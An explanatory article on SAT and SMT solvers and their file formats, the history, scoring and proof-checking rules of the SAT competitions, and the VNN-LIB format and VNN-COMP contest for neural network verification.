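# SAT and SMT competitions and the VNN-LIB standard for neural network verification

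## What solvers decide, and how a problem is written down for them

A solver is a program that decides whether anything satisfies every constraint in a given set. In the simplest version, propositional satisfiability (SAT), every unknown is either true or false. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) adds constraints on numbers, arrays and other data. Researchers in both fields have long exchanged test problems in shared file formats and compared their solvers in regular public contests.

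From 2019 on, researchers who prove properties of neural networks copied this arrangement. They write their questions in the VNN-LIB language, store the networks in the ONNX format, and since 2020 have held a yearly contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Their programs, called verifiers, also decide whether a set of constraints has a solution. The developers of Vehicle, a specification language for neural networks, suggest viewing verifiers as SMT solvers for one special domain.

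### Formulas

SAT solvers usually expect a formula as a list of clauses. Each clause joins variables, or negated variables, with "or", and a solution has to make every clause true. The following formula has three clauses and comes from a textbook example by Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*:

(p or r) and (not p or q) and (not q or not r)

A solver might begin by guessing that p is true, which satisfies (p or r). For (not p or q) to hold, q must then be true, and (not q or not r) forces r to be false. All the clauses now hold, so the answer is "sat", with the assignment p = true, q = true, r = false as evidence. If the guess had led to a contradiction, the solver would have gone back and tried p = false. This mixture of guessing and forced deduction is the DPLL algorithm (after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland), which underlies modern SAT solvers.

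The formula (p or q) and (not p) and (not q) has no solution, so the answer is "unsat". This answer is harder to check than "sat", which anyone can confirm by putting the values into the formula. An "unsat" answer is a claim about every possible assignment, and a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ of them. SAT is NP-complete, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time on the worst inputs. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this theoretical hardness with the everyday use of SAT solvers on a wide range of real problems.

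Unsat answers also make solvers useful for proving statements. A formula is true under every assignment exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. So to prove that a statement holds in all cases, one can give its negation to a solver, and the statement is proved if the solver answers unsat.

In an SMT formula, an inequality such as x + 3y + z ≤ 10 can stand where a SAT formula would have a true/false variable. This inequality is satisfiable, for example when x, y and z are all zero. SMT solvers commonly combine a SAT solver with a component that handles arithmetic. Given the constraints x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10, the SAT solver treats them as two unrelated variables, p and q, and makes both true. The arithmetic component rejects this because no number is both at most 0 and at least 10. The SMT solver then adds a clause that rules out the combination, which leaves the SAT solver no other assignment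 to try, so the answer is unsat.

The difficulty of an SMT problem depends on the arithmetic it uses. If the constraints contain only sums of variables with constant coefficients (linear arithmetic), the problem is NP-complete, like SAT, and good solvers can handle large formulas. If variables can be multiplied together, the best known algorithms need doubly exponential time in the worst case. If the constraints include functions such as cosine, no algorithm can decide every formula. Albarghouthi therefore uses linear arithmetic "for all practical purposes", and it can express a large class of neural networks.

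### Networks and queries

A neural network computes a function from one list of numbers to another. Each node multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which returns a positive number unchanged and turns everything else into 0. A ReLU network is then a function built from weighted sums and max(0, x), and nothing else. A very small one, with two inputs and a single node, will serve as the example throughout:

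f(x0, x1) = ReLU(x0 − x1)

If y0 is the output, the network can be written as a formula: if x0 − x1 > 0 (the ReLU is active), then y0 = x0 − x1, and if x0 − x1 ≤ 0 (the ReLU is inactive), then y0 = 0. A larger network needs one such formula per node, plus equations that connect the nodes, so the size of the translation grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

A network with N ReLUs has up to 2ᴺ cases, one for each pattern of active and inactive nodes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Their test networks, prototypes of a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, had 300 ReLUs each.

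A verifier decides whether any input in a given set can make a network produce a forbidden output. For the collision avoidance networks, the set might contain all situations in which another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and the forbidden output is the advice "clear of conflict".

According to Albarghouthi, the most-studied property is robustness, usually in a local form. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to x and to every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ. This norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. For a greyscale image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.1, the definition covers every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1. If pixel values are real numbers, there are infinitely many such images, and testing can only sample them.

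The definition applies to one chosen x, so a network may be robust at one image and not at another. Robustness also depends on δ. At one test input, Katz and colleagues found a change of label within a distance of 0.05 and proved that there is none within 0.025. Definitions of robustness vary slightly. The one in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) limits how far the output numbers may move and does not mention labels.

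Cordeiro and colleagues also state the problem in general form. The desired property is that P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every x, where P defines the inputs of interest and Q the acceptable outputs. The verifier searches for an x that makes P(x) true and Q(f(x)) false. These constraints are the query, and any solution is a counterexample to the property.

So the query describes the violation, and unsat is the good answer. This confuses most people at first. Suppose that x0 lies in [0, 0.5] and x1 in [0, 1], and that the output of the example network should stay below 0.8. The query is

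0 ≤ x0 ≤ 0.5, 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, y0 = ReLU(x0 − x1), y0 ≥ 0.8

The difference x0 − x1 is largest when x0 = 0.5 and x1 = 0, so f never exceeds 0.5. The query is unsat and the property holds. If the output must instead stay below 0.4, the last constraint becomes y0 ≥ 0.4, and the input (0.5, 0), with output 0.5, satisfies every constraint.

| Desired property | Constraint in the query | Answer | Verdict on the property |
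|---|---|---|---|
| y0 < 0.8 | y0 ≥ 0.8 | unsat | holds |
| y0 < 0.4 | y0 ≥ 0.4 | sat, counterexample (0.5, 0) | fails |

VNN-COMP follows the same convention. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, its specifications define counterexamples. For local robustness, a counterexample is an input on which some other class scores highest. With ten classes, this condition is an "or" over the nine other classes.

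Cordeiro and colleagues consider it a weakness of VNN-LIB that users must do this negation by hand. The step is easy to get wrong, and the wrong answer looks plausible. Someone who forgets to negate and submits y0 < 0.8 gets sat, perhaps with the input (0, 0), and concludes that a true property is false. Choosing between strict and non-strict inequalities also needs care, because it can change the answer. The example network's maximum output over its input region is 0.5, which it reaches at exactly one point, so y0 ≥ 0.5 is sat while y0 > 0.5 is unsat.

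### How a verifier reaches its answer

Verifiers are often described as sound or complete. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) defines a sound verifier as one that produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and a complete verifier as one that produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time.

A verifier that answers unsat to y0 ≥ 0.4 is unsound, and the error is dangerous because its user will rely on a property that does not hold. A false sat is less of a worry because the user can check it by running the network on the supposed counterexample. A verifier that answers "unknown" to both example queries is sound, since it has made no mistake, but it is incomplete and not much use. Completeness only guarantees an answer if the verifier has as much time as it needs, so a complete verifier may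 still finish with no answer under a time limit.

Most methods start with bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for each node, layer by layer, from the limits on the inputs. The simplest version uses plain intervals. In the example, x0 − x1 is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends shows that y0 lies in [0, 0.5]. This rules out y0 ≥ 0.8 without any search. It does not settle y0 ≥ 0.4, because 0.4 lies inside the interval and the network may not reach values that high.

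Here the interval is exact. In bigger networks it is often far too wide, because interval arithmetic doesn't track how values depend on each other. Albarghouthi shows this with a network that adds x and −x. The output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] the intervals for x and −x are [0, 1] and [−1, 0], and their sum is [−1, 1]. More precise methods carry linear expressions through the network instead of numbers, so that x and −x cancel. They take more computation and can still give bounds too loose to decide a query.

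The verifier uses branch and bound on the undecided queries. It splits the problem into cases, computes new bounds for each, discards the cases in which the bounds exclude a violation, and splits the rest again. The query is sat if any case is sat, and unsat once every case has been discarded.

One can split the inputs. For y0 ≥ 0.4, cut the range of x1 in half. When x1 is in [0.5, 1], the difference x0 − x1 is never positive, y0 is 0, and this half is finished. The other half still gives y0 in [0, 0.5], so cut x0 in half next. The part with x0 in [0, 0.25] cannot get above 0.25 and drops out. If the verifier goes on in this way, halving x1 and x0 in turn and always following the piece that contains the corner (0.5, 0), then after eight cuts it reaches a box in which x0 is at least 0.46875 and x1 at most 0.0625. The output there is at least 0.40625, so every point in the box is a counterexample.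 (Running the network on a few corners of the region would have found one sooner.)

Splitting on the ReLU is quicker here. In the inactive case, y0 = 0 and there is no violation. In the active case, y0 = x0 − x1, so the problem is linear and a standard linear solver returns a solution such as (0.5, 0). The method is complete for any ReLU network because there are finitely many patterns of active and inactive ReLUs, and each leaves only a linear problem. But a network with N ReLUs may have 2ᴺ patterns, so the method is practical for large networks only if the solver can discard most of them early.

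The order of the splits makes a large difference to how long verification takes. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives the example of a small network, −ReLU(2a) + ReLU(a − b), with a in [−1, 1] and b in [0, 1]. The verifier must determine whether the output can be −0.5 or less. If it splits first on ReLU(2a), then in the inactive case a is at most 0, so a − b is also at most 0. Both ReLUs return 0, and the case is closed. If it starts with ReLU(a − b), neither case determines what the other ReLU does, and it has to keep splitting. Swisa and Katz trained a program to choose the splits in an existing verifier, which cut the average running time by between 6 and 56 percent, depending on the comparison.

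Most modern verifiers combine bound propagation with case splitting (*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, 2026). This combination suits current hardware because the cases are separate problems, so a graphics processor can compute bounds for many of them in parallel (*Closing the Loop*, 2026).

### What a common format and a contest are for

A problem must be written to a file before a solver can work on it. For SAT, it is enough to number the variables and list the clauses, which the DIMACS CNF format does in plain text. SMT has a richer language, and the organisers of SMT-COMP, the contest for SMT solvers, point out that this leaves room for disagreement about the logic itself, such as whether functions are total or partial. Translating between two tools' formats is then complicated, and sometimes it is not even clear what a correct translation would be. The SMT-LIB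 standard therefore fixes the meaning of a file as well as its notation.

A query about a neural network also needs the network itself, which may have millions of weights. VNN-LIB leaves the network in a separate ONNX file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that this is deliberate, so that verifiers can work on the file people deploy rather than a re-encoded copy.

A common format lets people pose problems without knowing which program will solve them. If five tools generate queries and ten verifiers each have their own input format, connecting every tool to every verifier takes fifty translators. A shared format reduces this to one writer for each tool and one reader for each verifier, or fifteen programs. Roy and colleagues describe SMT-LIB as an interface that does not depend on any one solver, and they want VNN-LIB to play the same role for neural networks.

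A shared format should also let a field build a common set of test problems. Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli (2026) write in *The SMT-LIB Standard* that the SMT-LIB initiative aims for both a large library of such problems and the adoption of common languages.

In a contest, the organisers run all the programs on the same problems under one set of rules, whereas developers who evaluate their own program choose the problems, the machine and the time limit. Each instance in VNN-COMP consists of one network, one property and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one image classifier with a hundred different images. Ladner and colleagues say the contest aims to compare the scalability and speed of methods objectively. When VNN-COMP began in 2020, its founders also hoped to bring together researchers working on the problem and help shape the direction of the field. The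 contest depends on the format, since the organisers have to give every program the same instance. It also gives developers a reason to adopt the format, because their verifiers must be able to read the files to compete.

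## The DIMACS format and the SAT competitions, from 1992

SAT researchers held their first contest in Paderborn, Germany, in 1991–92. DIMACS, a research centre for discrete mathematics and theoretical computer science at Rutgers University, ran the second in 1992 and 1993. This "implementation challenge" covered three hard problems: finding large cliques in graphs, colouring graphs, and satisfiability. The SAT file format came with this challenge and was proposed by Michael Trick in 1992, according to Bacchus and Walsh's *A non-CNF DIMACS style*.

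DIMACS's *Satisfiability Suggested Format* (1993) is a short, tentative document. It opens with a request for comments and a warning that the format is not yet official, and participants were free to ignore the format. One sentence mentions "node or arc descriptor lines", which must be left over from the companion format for graphs, since a SAT file has no nodes or arcs. Solvers in the SAT competitions still read this format more than thirty years later.

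### A complete file

The formula from the previous section, (p or r) and (not p or q) and (not q or not r), looks like this in DIMACS CNF:

```
c p is 1, q is 2, r is 3
p cnf 3 3
1 3 0
-1 2 0
-2 -3 0
```

The first line is a comment, which programs skip. The second is the problem line, where "p" stands for "problem", not the variable p. Next, "cnf" stands for conjunctive normal form, a list of clauses that must all hold, and the two numbers are the counts of variables and clauses, here three of each. Each remaining line is a clause. A number stands for a variable, a minus sign negates it, and 0 marks the end of the clause, so "-1 2 0" means (not p or q).

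Under the current rules, a solver could reply:

```
s SATISFIABLE
v 1 2 -3 0
```

The second line assigns true to p and q and false to r. One can check this by confirming that every clause contains at least one number from the "v" line. Here 1 satisfies the first clause, 2 the second and -3 the third.

A program can read such a file one integer at a time and start a new clause after every 0. Line breaks don't matter, and the format has no brackets, nesting or names to look up. DIMACS recommended awk, a small Unix text-processing tool, to people who wanted to translate files to and from their own formats.

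The meaning of a DIMACS file is just as simple, since it depends only on "and", "or" and "not". The integers in its clauses only label variables, so the format needs no rules for division by zero or rounding.

Disagreements about the format are limited to notation. The 1993 document requires a 0 after every clause, but its sample file leaves out the last one. Some parsers allow comments only at the beginning of a file, while others accept them anywhere. According to *DIMACS CNF*, a page in the manual of the solver Varisat, the solver accepts any common variation.

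Programs can still misread a simple format. Biere (2023) revived solvers from as far back as 1997 for a comparison and found that several had a fixed maximum line or clause length and silently cut off anything longer. A clause with fewer entries is harder to satisfy, so such a solver could report a satisfiable formula as unsat. This is clearly a bug in the solver rather than another defensible reading of the file.

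The 1993 document also defined a richer format, with nested "and", "or" and "not", for problems that become larger when rewritten as clauses. Bacchus and Walsh report that it was little used. It was also easier to get wrong. The document's sample file is missing a minus sign, so it does not match the formula printed above it.

The drawback of the simpler format is that people can hardly read it. Unless the comments explain what variable 4,017 stood for, its meaning is lost. In *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) asked whether solvers should start to accept names as well as numbers. The Karlsruhe research group SAtRes reports in *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) that Fichte and colleagues presented a way for AI agents to work out from a plain CNF file how its author had encoded the original problem, at a workshop in July 2026.

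### The competition of 2002

Another contest was held in Beijing in 1996, and the next came six years later. By then, researchers could get shared test problems in DIMACS CNF from SATLIB, an online library, and a website called SAT-Ex published the results of many solvers on classic problems. SAT-Ex ran all the solvers on the same computer to keep the times comparable. Adding a solver took only a few days of computing, but adding a set of problems took far longer because every existing solver had to be run on it.

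In 2001 a new solver, Chaff, beat the existing solvers on many structured problems. Its developers had built it for formulas with more than 100,000 variables, mostly from hardware checking. Simon, Le Berre and Hirsch organised a contest to get a new overall picture of the field after this "revolution", as they described it in *The SAT2002 Competition* (2002). The contest included about 30 solvers and 2,300 instances, and used more than two years of processor time on machines at the University of Cincinnati.

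The organizers sorted the instances into industrial, handmade and random ones. For each group they made two rankings, one for complete solvers only and one that also included incomplete solvers, which can find solutions but cannot prove that none exists. Before the runs they renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses. In the first round, solvers had 40 minutes per instance, except for random instances, which ran on faster machines with a limit of 20 minutes. The five best solvers in each category then had six hours per instance on a selection of the unsolved ones.

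For the first-round score, the organisers grouped related instances into series, and a solver earned credit for a series if it solved at least one instance in it. This favoured solvers that could handle many kinds of problem over those that solved many variants of one. On industrial problems, zChaff, a version of Chaff, solved 23 series, Limmat 22 and Berkmin 18.

Simon and colleagues report several problems with the competition. To save time, they did not run a solver on the larger instances in a series if it had failed on a smaller one. This rule works for some puzzles, but in hardware checking a larger instance can be easier. Because of the rule, two solvers were not run on an instance that went unsolved in the first round, and each later solved it in less than 2,000 seconds. Berkmin crashed on more than 100 instances because its developers had never tested one of its two engines on Linux.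 A solver called lsat easily solved some small instances that nearly all other solvers failed on, but it gave a wrong answer on another instance and became ineligible for an award.

### Tracks, instances and source code

A competition has taken place every year since 2002, though in some years it was a smaller "SAT Race" or, in 2012, a "SAT Challenge". Järvisalo, Le Berre and colleagues (2012), in *The International SAT Solver Competitions*, counted 78 solvers in the main track of 2011. Their results show that size is a poor guide to difficulty in SAT. By then the largest application instance that any solver had solved contained 10 million variables and 32 million clauses, yet the smallest handmade instance that none could solve had 141 variables and 292 clauses.

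The tracks change from year to year. Froleyks, Heule and colleagues (2021), in *SAT Competition 2020*, describe seven of them:

- the Main track, for solvers that run sequentially, on structured problems from many applications;
- the Parallel and Cloud tracks, for solvers that use many processor cores or many machines;
- the Incremental Library track, in which another program calls the solver repeatedly with related formulas;
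- the Planning track, on problems from a single application;
- the "Glucose hack" track, for small changes to the existing solver Glucose;
- the No-Limits track, for solvers that do not meet the Main track's conditions.

The organisers need problems for the Main track that developers have not already tuned their solvers on. Since 2017 they have obtained many of these from the participants, under a rule called "bring your own benchmarks". Each team must submit 20 new instances. At least ten must be of reasonable difficulty, which now means that the older solver Minisat takes more than a minute to solve them and the team's own solver takes less than an hour.

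In 2020, 27 authors submitted 1,260 new instances. The organisers removed those that Minisat could solve within ten minutes, which left 1,012. They then drew at random up to seven satisfiable and seven unsatisfiable instances per author, and filled any gap up to 14 with instances whose answer nobody knew yet. From the resulting 308 instances, they dropped eight, then added 100 from earlier years for a total of 400. The limit of 14 per author matters because one author had submitted 393 instances, and because teams tend to submit problems that their own solvers handle well.

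At the time of Järvisalo and colleagues' article, the competition's winners had to open their source code for research. In 2020 the No-Limits track still accepted closed-source solvers, but the organisers ran them only on that year's new instances, because such a solver might contain a table of known answers. Under the 2026 *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, every entrant must open their code for research.

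Open code lets people build on each other's solvers, and the hack tracks encourage this. A "hack" must change fewer than 1,000 characters of a given solver. Students can take part without writing a solver from scratch, and if a hack does well, it is fairly clear which idea was responsible. According to the University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* (2026), the competition gave Armin Biere a special award in 2026 because many winning solvers were based on his open-source ones.

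However, entrants may not simply bundle solvers by different groups into one program. Järvisalo and colleagues point out that packaging the previous winners is an easy way to do well, but such a package cannot solve anything its parts could not already solve. In 2011 Olivier Roussel, one of the organisers, entered a package that just ran a few existing solvers side by side, as a lower bound for others to beat, and it did surprisingly well.

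### The PAR-2 score

The score in current use is PAR-2, for "penalised average runtime". A solved instance counts for the number of seconds the solver took and an unsolved one for twice the time limit. The score is the average over all instances, so lower is better. With the Main track's limit of 5,000 seconds, an unsolved instance costs 10,000. Here is an invented contest with four instances:

| Instance | Solver A (seconds) | Solver B (seconds) |
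|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 3,500 |
| 4 | no answer: 10,000 | 4,800 |
| PAR-2 | 12,000 / 4 = 3,000 | 12,800 / 4 = 3,200 |

Solver A wins although it solved one instance fewer. This also happens in real contests. In 2020, CMS-ccnr-lsids took third place with 248 of 400 instances solved and a score of 4,266.7, while CaDiCaL-alluip-trail solved 250 but had a worse score of 4,428.1. These figures imply that CMS-ccnr-lsids took about 750 seconds on average per solved instance and CaDiCaL-alluip-trail about 1,085.

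The factor of two is a convention. A larger penalty would bring the ranking closer to a plain count of solved instances. The organisers ranked solvers by that count around 2011, using time only to break ties.

### Wrong answers

The competitions remove a solver from the ranking if it answers wrongly, whereas a solver that gives up only loses points. The rules on wrong answers have become stricter over time. In 2002 the organisers treated a false assignment as "unknown", since a solver might have run out of time while printing it. They disqualified a solver only if it answered unsat on an instance known to be satisfiable. By 2012 a false assignment also led to disqualification. In 2020 the organisers disqualified six of the 64 entries to the Main track for this reason, and moved another four to the No-Limits track because their proofs of unsatisfiability were invalid. Under the 2026 rules,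 an incorrect proof also leads to disqualification.

Without proofs, a false unsat answer can be detected only if somebody knows or finds a satisfying assignment. This check is weak where it matters most, on hard instances that only one solver can decide. In the second round of 2002, only zChaff answered unsat on a circuit problem with 194,762 variables whose status had been unknown. Simon and colleagues marked this answer, and several others like it, with a note that no proof existed and one had to trust the solver.

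### What a proof looks like

Modern solvers react to a contradiction by recording a new clause that rules out the combination of guesses behind it. If the formula has no solution, the solver eventually derives the empty clause, which has no entries and which nothing can satisfy. A proof is more or less a log of the recorded clauses in order. Take a formula with two variables and all four possible two-variable clauses:

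```
p cnf 2 4
1 2 0
1 -2 0
-1 2 0
-1 -2 0
```

Every assignment violates one of the clauses, so the formula is unsatisfiable. A proof of this can be four lines long:

```
1 0
d 1 2 0
d 1 -2 0
0
```

The first line adds the clause "variable 1 is true". To check it, a separate program assumes that variable 1 is false and makes only forced deductions. The clause "1 2" forces variable 2 to be true, but "1 -2" forces it to be false. This contradiction shows that the new clause follows from the formula. The test is called reverse unit propagation, or RUP.

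The next two lines, marked "d", delete clauses that are no longer needed because variable 1 must be true. The final line completes the proof by adding the empty clause. This step is valid because variable 1 is true, so "-1 2" forces variable 2 to be true, which violates "-1 -2". A file containing only the final 0 would fail, because none of the original clauses forces a value by itself and the checker does not try out values.

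RUP steps with deletions make up the DRUP format. Deletions prove nothing, but they keep the checker from dragging along millions of obsolete clauses.

Some solver techniques add clauses that do not follow from the formula, and DRUP cannot justify these. A solver may, for instance, introduce a new variable 3 as an abbreviation for "1 and 2", with these clauses:

```
3 -1 -2 0
-3 1 0
-3 2 0
```

Variable 3 does not appear in the original formula, so the formula cannot imply anything about it. Adding the clauses is still harmless, because any solution to the original formula can be extended with a suitable value for variable 3. The DRAT format, short for "deletion resolution asymmetric tautology", allows such a step if the new clause C contains an entry l such that, for every existing clause D with the negation of l, the clause made of C and the rest of D passes the RUP test. If an old solution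 violates C, making l true repairs it. This could only break clauses with the negation of l, and the condition guarantees that each of them has another true entry.

In the example, no clause contains -3 when the solver adds the first line, so there is nothing to test. For the second line, l is -3, and the only clause with 3 is the first. The combined clause is "-3 1 -1 -2", which is always true because it contains both 1 and -1. The third line works the same way.

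*The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) lists ease of output as the first design goal, so that many solvers would support the format, and compactness as the second. A DRAT proof does not record which earlier clauses justify a step, so it is easy to write, but the checker has to find those clauses. Resolution proofs, an older alternative, list the clauses used at each step. They are faster to check, but much larger and harder for a solver to produce.

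### How proofs became compulsory

At first, only a separate track required proofs. Allen Van Gelder ran this track several times, and *Rules of the 2011 SAT Competition* (Järvisalo, Le Berre and Roussel, 2011) still required proofs only in that track.

In 2013 the organisers required proofs in the tracks for unsatisfiable instances. SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2013) describes the three accepted formats, one based on resolution and two on RUP. To make compliance easier, the SAT Competition (2013) website offered a patch that made Minisat write DRUP proofs. Every participant chose a format based on RUP.

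The next year the organisers accepted only DRAT. According to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014), they dropped resolution because nobody had shown interest in it for years, and DRAT was backwards compatible with RUP and DRUP, so existing code still worked. Even with the compact formats, a few proofs in 2014 exceeded the 100 gigabytes of local storage (*Certified UNSAT*). By 2016 the proof requirement covered the Main track.

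A checker can have bugs too, so in 2020 the organisers checked each proof twice. DRAT-trim first verified the proof and rewrote it in a format called LRAT, which adds hints about which clauses to use. A second checker, cake_lpr, then checked the LRAT version. cake_lpr is formally verified, meaning that it has been mathematically proved to work correctly. DRAT-trim had 45,000 seconds per proof, nine times the solver's time limit. If it could not finish, the solver got no credit for the instance. cake_lpr sometimes ran out of time or memory, but it never rejected a proof that DRAT-trim had accepted.

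The proof format was less settled than the problem format. Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo (2020), in *Frying the Egg, Roasting the Chicken*, found that a large fraction of the proofs from a recent competition did not follow the DRAT standard as written. The problem was deletions of unit clauses (clauses with a single entry), which the usual checkers ignored. Solver developers had in effect been writing proofs for the checkers rather than the specification. The unsat results were not in doubt, because a checker that ignores a deletion still tests every added clause, though against a longer list of clauses than intended.

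DRAT also favours some techniques over others, since a solver can only use techniques it can justify in the proof. Symmetry breaking, for example, spares the solver from searching through cases that mirror each other, but it is awkward to express in DRAT. In 2023, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, the organisers let participants choose between proof checkers for the first time. The three options in 2025 were cake_lpr, GRAT, and VeriPB, which works with linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. For 2026, SAT Competition's *Output Format* adds a fourth option, which supports a stronger kind of proof step called substitution redundancy. In all four options, a formally verified checker does the final check.

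### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The 2025 Main track had 26 solvers and 400 instances. AE-Kissat-MAB won with 327 solved and a PAR-2 score of 2,264.73, followed by Kissat-public and Kissat-VSA. All three are named after Kissat, one of Biere's solvers. The competition had moved to new machines with 30 gigabytes of memory instead of the 128 developers were used to. Some runs crashed on huge instances or big proofs, and Codel and colleagues wondered whether to limit the size of the benchmarks or find more memory. They also reported that checking a proof now takes roughly as long as solving the instance, and asked whether a future track should add the two times.

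The winner of the Main track in 2026, satsuma-iter+kissat, combines Kissat with the symmetry-breaking tool Satsuma. It solved 276 instances, fewer than the 2025 winner, but the instances change every year, so the two totals do not show whether solvers got better or worse.

Mallob, a solver from the SAtRes group that runs on many processors at once, won the 2026 Parallel track by solving 300 instances, with 32 cores and a limit of 1,000 seconds per instance. The runner-up solved 282. In the Cloud track, where Mallob was the only qualified entrant, it solved 301 instances with 800 cores and a limit of 200 seconds each. The organisers had skipped the Cloud track in 2025 because it was too much work for the staff at Amazon, whose computers it uses.

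None of these parallel runs needed a proof of unsatisfiability. Froleyks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that proofs would be desirable, but that no one knew how to log them efficiently when many solver threads exchange clauses. In 2026 SAtRes presented PalRUP, a proof format that lets such threads write proofs in parallel and checkers verify them in parallel. The group also entered a version of Mallob that checks its reasoning while it runs. This version was significantly weaker than the unchecked one, but checking may not account for the whole difference because the two versions also used different underlying solvers.

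## How much SAT solvers improved, and what the competitions contributed

Most of the test problems from the DIMACS challenge of 1992–93 are no longer hard. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran the 2016 solver Glucose on all 241. It solved 225, nearly all in under a second. But their computer was much faster than anything available in 1992, so this result alone doesn't show how much the solvers improved.

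### Old solvers on new computers, and the reverse

To separate the two effects, Fichte and colleagues ran three old solvers and three new ones on both a 2019 computer and a 1999 computer (a Pentium III running at 467 megahertz). Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 instances. The table shows how many instances were solved.

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
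|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 instances on average, while the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. Both teams reach 124 if we count every instance solved by at least one of a team's three solvers. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

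The table also shows that better solvers and better hardware reinforce each other. Compared with running old solvers on the old computer, switching only the computer adds 27 solved instances on average, switching only the solvers adds 41, and switching both adds 138. MapleSat19 solved the most instances on the new computer but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one, perhaps partly because its developers had tuned it for modern hardware.

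The experimenters did not check the solvers' answers, and *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) calls the experiment "bogus" for this reason. For example, zChaff reports one unsatisfiable instance as satisfiable within 0.1 seconds, before making a single guess, and Grasp makes the same mistake. Biere, Fleury and colleagues found nine more discrepancies for the old solvers on the new computer, and seven for the new solvers on an old Sparc machine. They say the new solvers would look much better if these were taken into account. However, the choice of instances may have favored the new solvers, because all 200 came from contests in 2009 and 2012 and the developers of the new solvers could have tuned on them.

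### Thirty years of solvers on the same machines

Biere and colleagues held the hardware fixed by running 24 solvers, from the winner of the 1992 contest to the winner of 2022, on identical computers from 2016 with a limit of 5,000 seconds. The 2,000 instances came from the competitions of 2002, 2011 and 2019 to 2022. Some of the old code survived only on its developers' old computers, and several solvers needed repairs before they would compile or read large files correctly. After the repairs, the solvers' answers showed no discrepancies.

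On all six sets, newer solvers generally solved more instances, and the six solvers from before 2005 took the last six places. The newest solvers followed this pattern less closely. On the 2022 instances, for example, the 2021 winner ranked above the 2022 winner.

SAT solvers improved slightly in most years, with a larger jump every three to five years. One jump came around 2005 from preprocessing, which simplifies a formula before the search begins. A later one came from combining techniques, including local search, which starts from a complete assignment and repairs it step by step.

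The museum was meant to refute a claim by Karem Sakallah and Joao Marques-Silva, the developers of GRASP, that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in almost two decades. The results show large progress over that period. Whether that progress includes a "breakthrough" depends partly on how one defines the word, since many small improvements can add up to a large one without any new central idea.

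### Ideas, industrial demand and open code

Solvers improved while the competitions were running, but this doesn't prove that the competitions caused the improvement. Two of the most important ideas are older than the regular competitions, which began in 2002.

The first is clause learning, which Marques-Silva and Sakallah introduced in GRASP in 1996. Suppose a solver has tentatively set variables 1 to 20 to true, and the last assignment leads to a contradiction that involves only variables 3 and 20. A plain DPLL solver undoes the last assignment but does not record the reason, so it may run into the same contradiction again after every change to variables 4 to 19. GRASP instead adds the clause "not 3 or not 20", so from then on it sets variable 20 to false whenever variable 3 is true.

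The second is the fast data structure in Chaff (2001). A clause forces a deduction only when all its entries but one are false, so a solver has to detect when this happens. Chaff watches two entries in each clause and doesn't check the clause until one of them becomes false. In a clause with 50 entries, most of the other 48 can change without the solver doing any work. Chaff also had a quick method for choosing the next variable to guess, based on recent contradictions.

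Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers that Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style to represent different periods, which gives a rough measure of how much clause learning helps. On the 2019 computer, Knuth's DPLL solver solved 4 of the 200 instances and his clause-learning solver solved 98. With a preprocessor, they solved 45 and 104. Clause learning therefore makes a very large difference, although the newest solvers in the experiment solved about 190. It also needed a good implementation. In the museum's four most recent sets, GRASP, which learns clauses, came last, behind the 1992 winner, which does not.

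The dates therefore suggest that the regular contests were not the source of these ideas. The shared format and test problems could still have been a source, since researchers already had them in 1993.

Industrial demand is another possible cause. Chaff's developers wanted to solve large formulas from hardware verification, and would have wanted to without any contest. The two influences are hard to separate after 2002, because the competitions then used industrial problems as test instances.

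Open code also made progress easier. In 2003, Niklas Eén and Niklas Sörensson released MiniSat, a compact, readable solver that others could build on. A combination of MiniSat and the preprocessor SatELite won the 2005 competition by a wide margin, and the 2010 winner, CryptoMiniSat, was also based on MiniSat. The competition's hack tracks used MiniSat at first, later Glucose and, according to SAT Competition, CaDiCaL in 2024. Glucose became the basis of the MapleSAT solvers, which won from 2016 to 2018. Modified versions of Kissat, the 2020 winner, won in 2021 and 2022.

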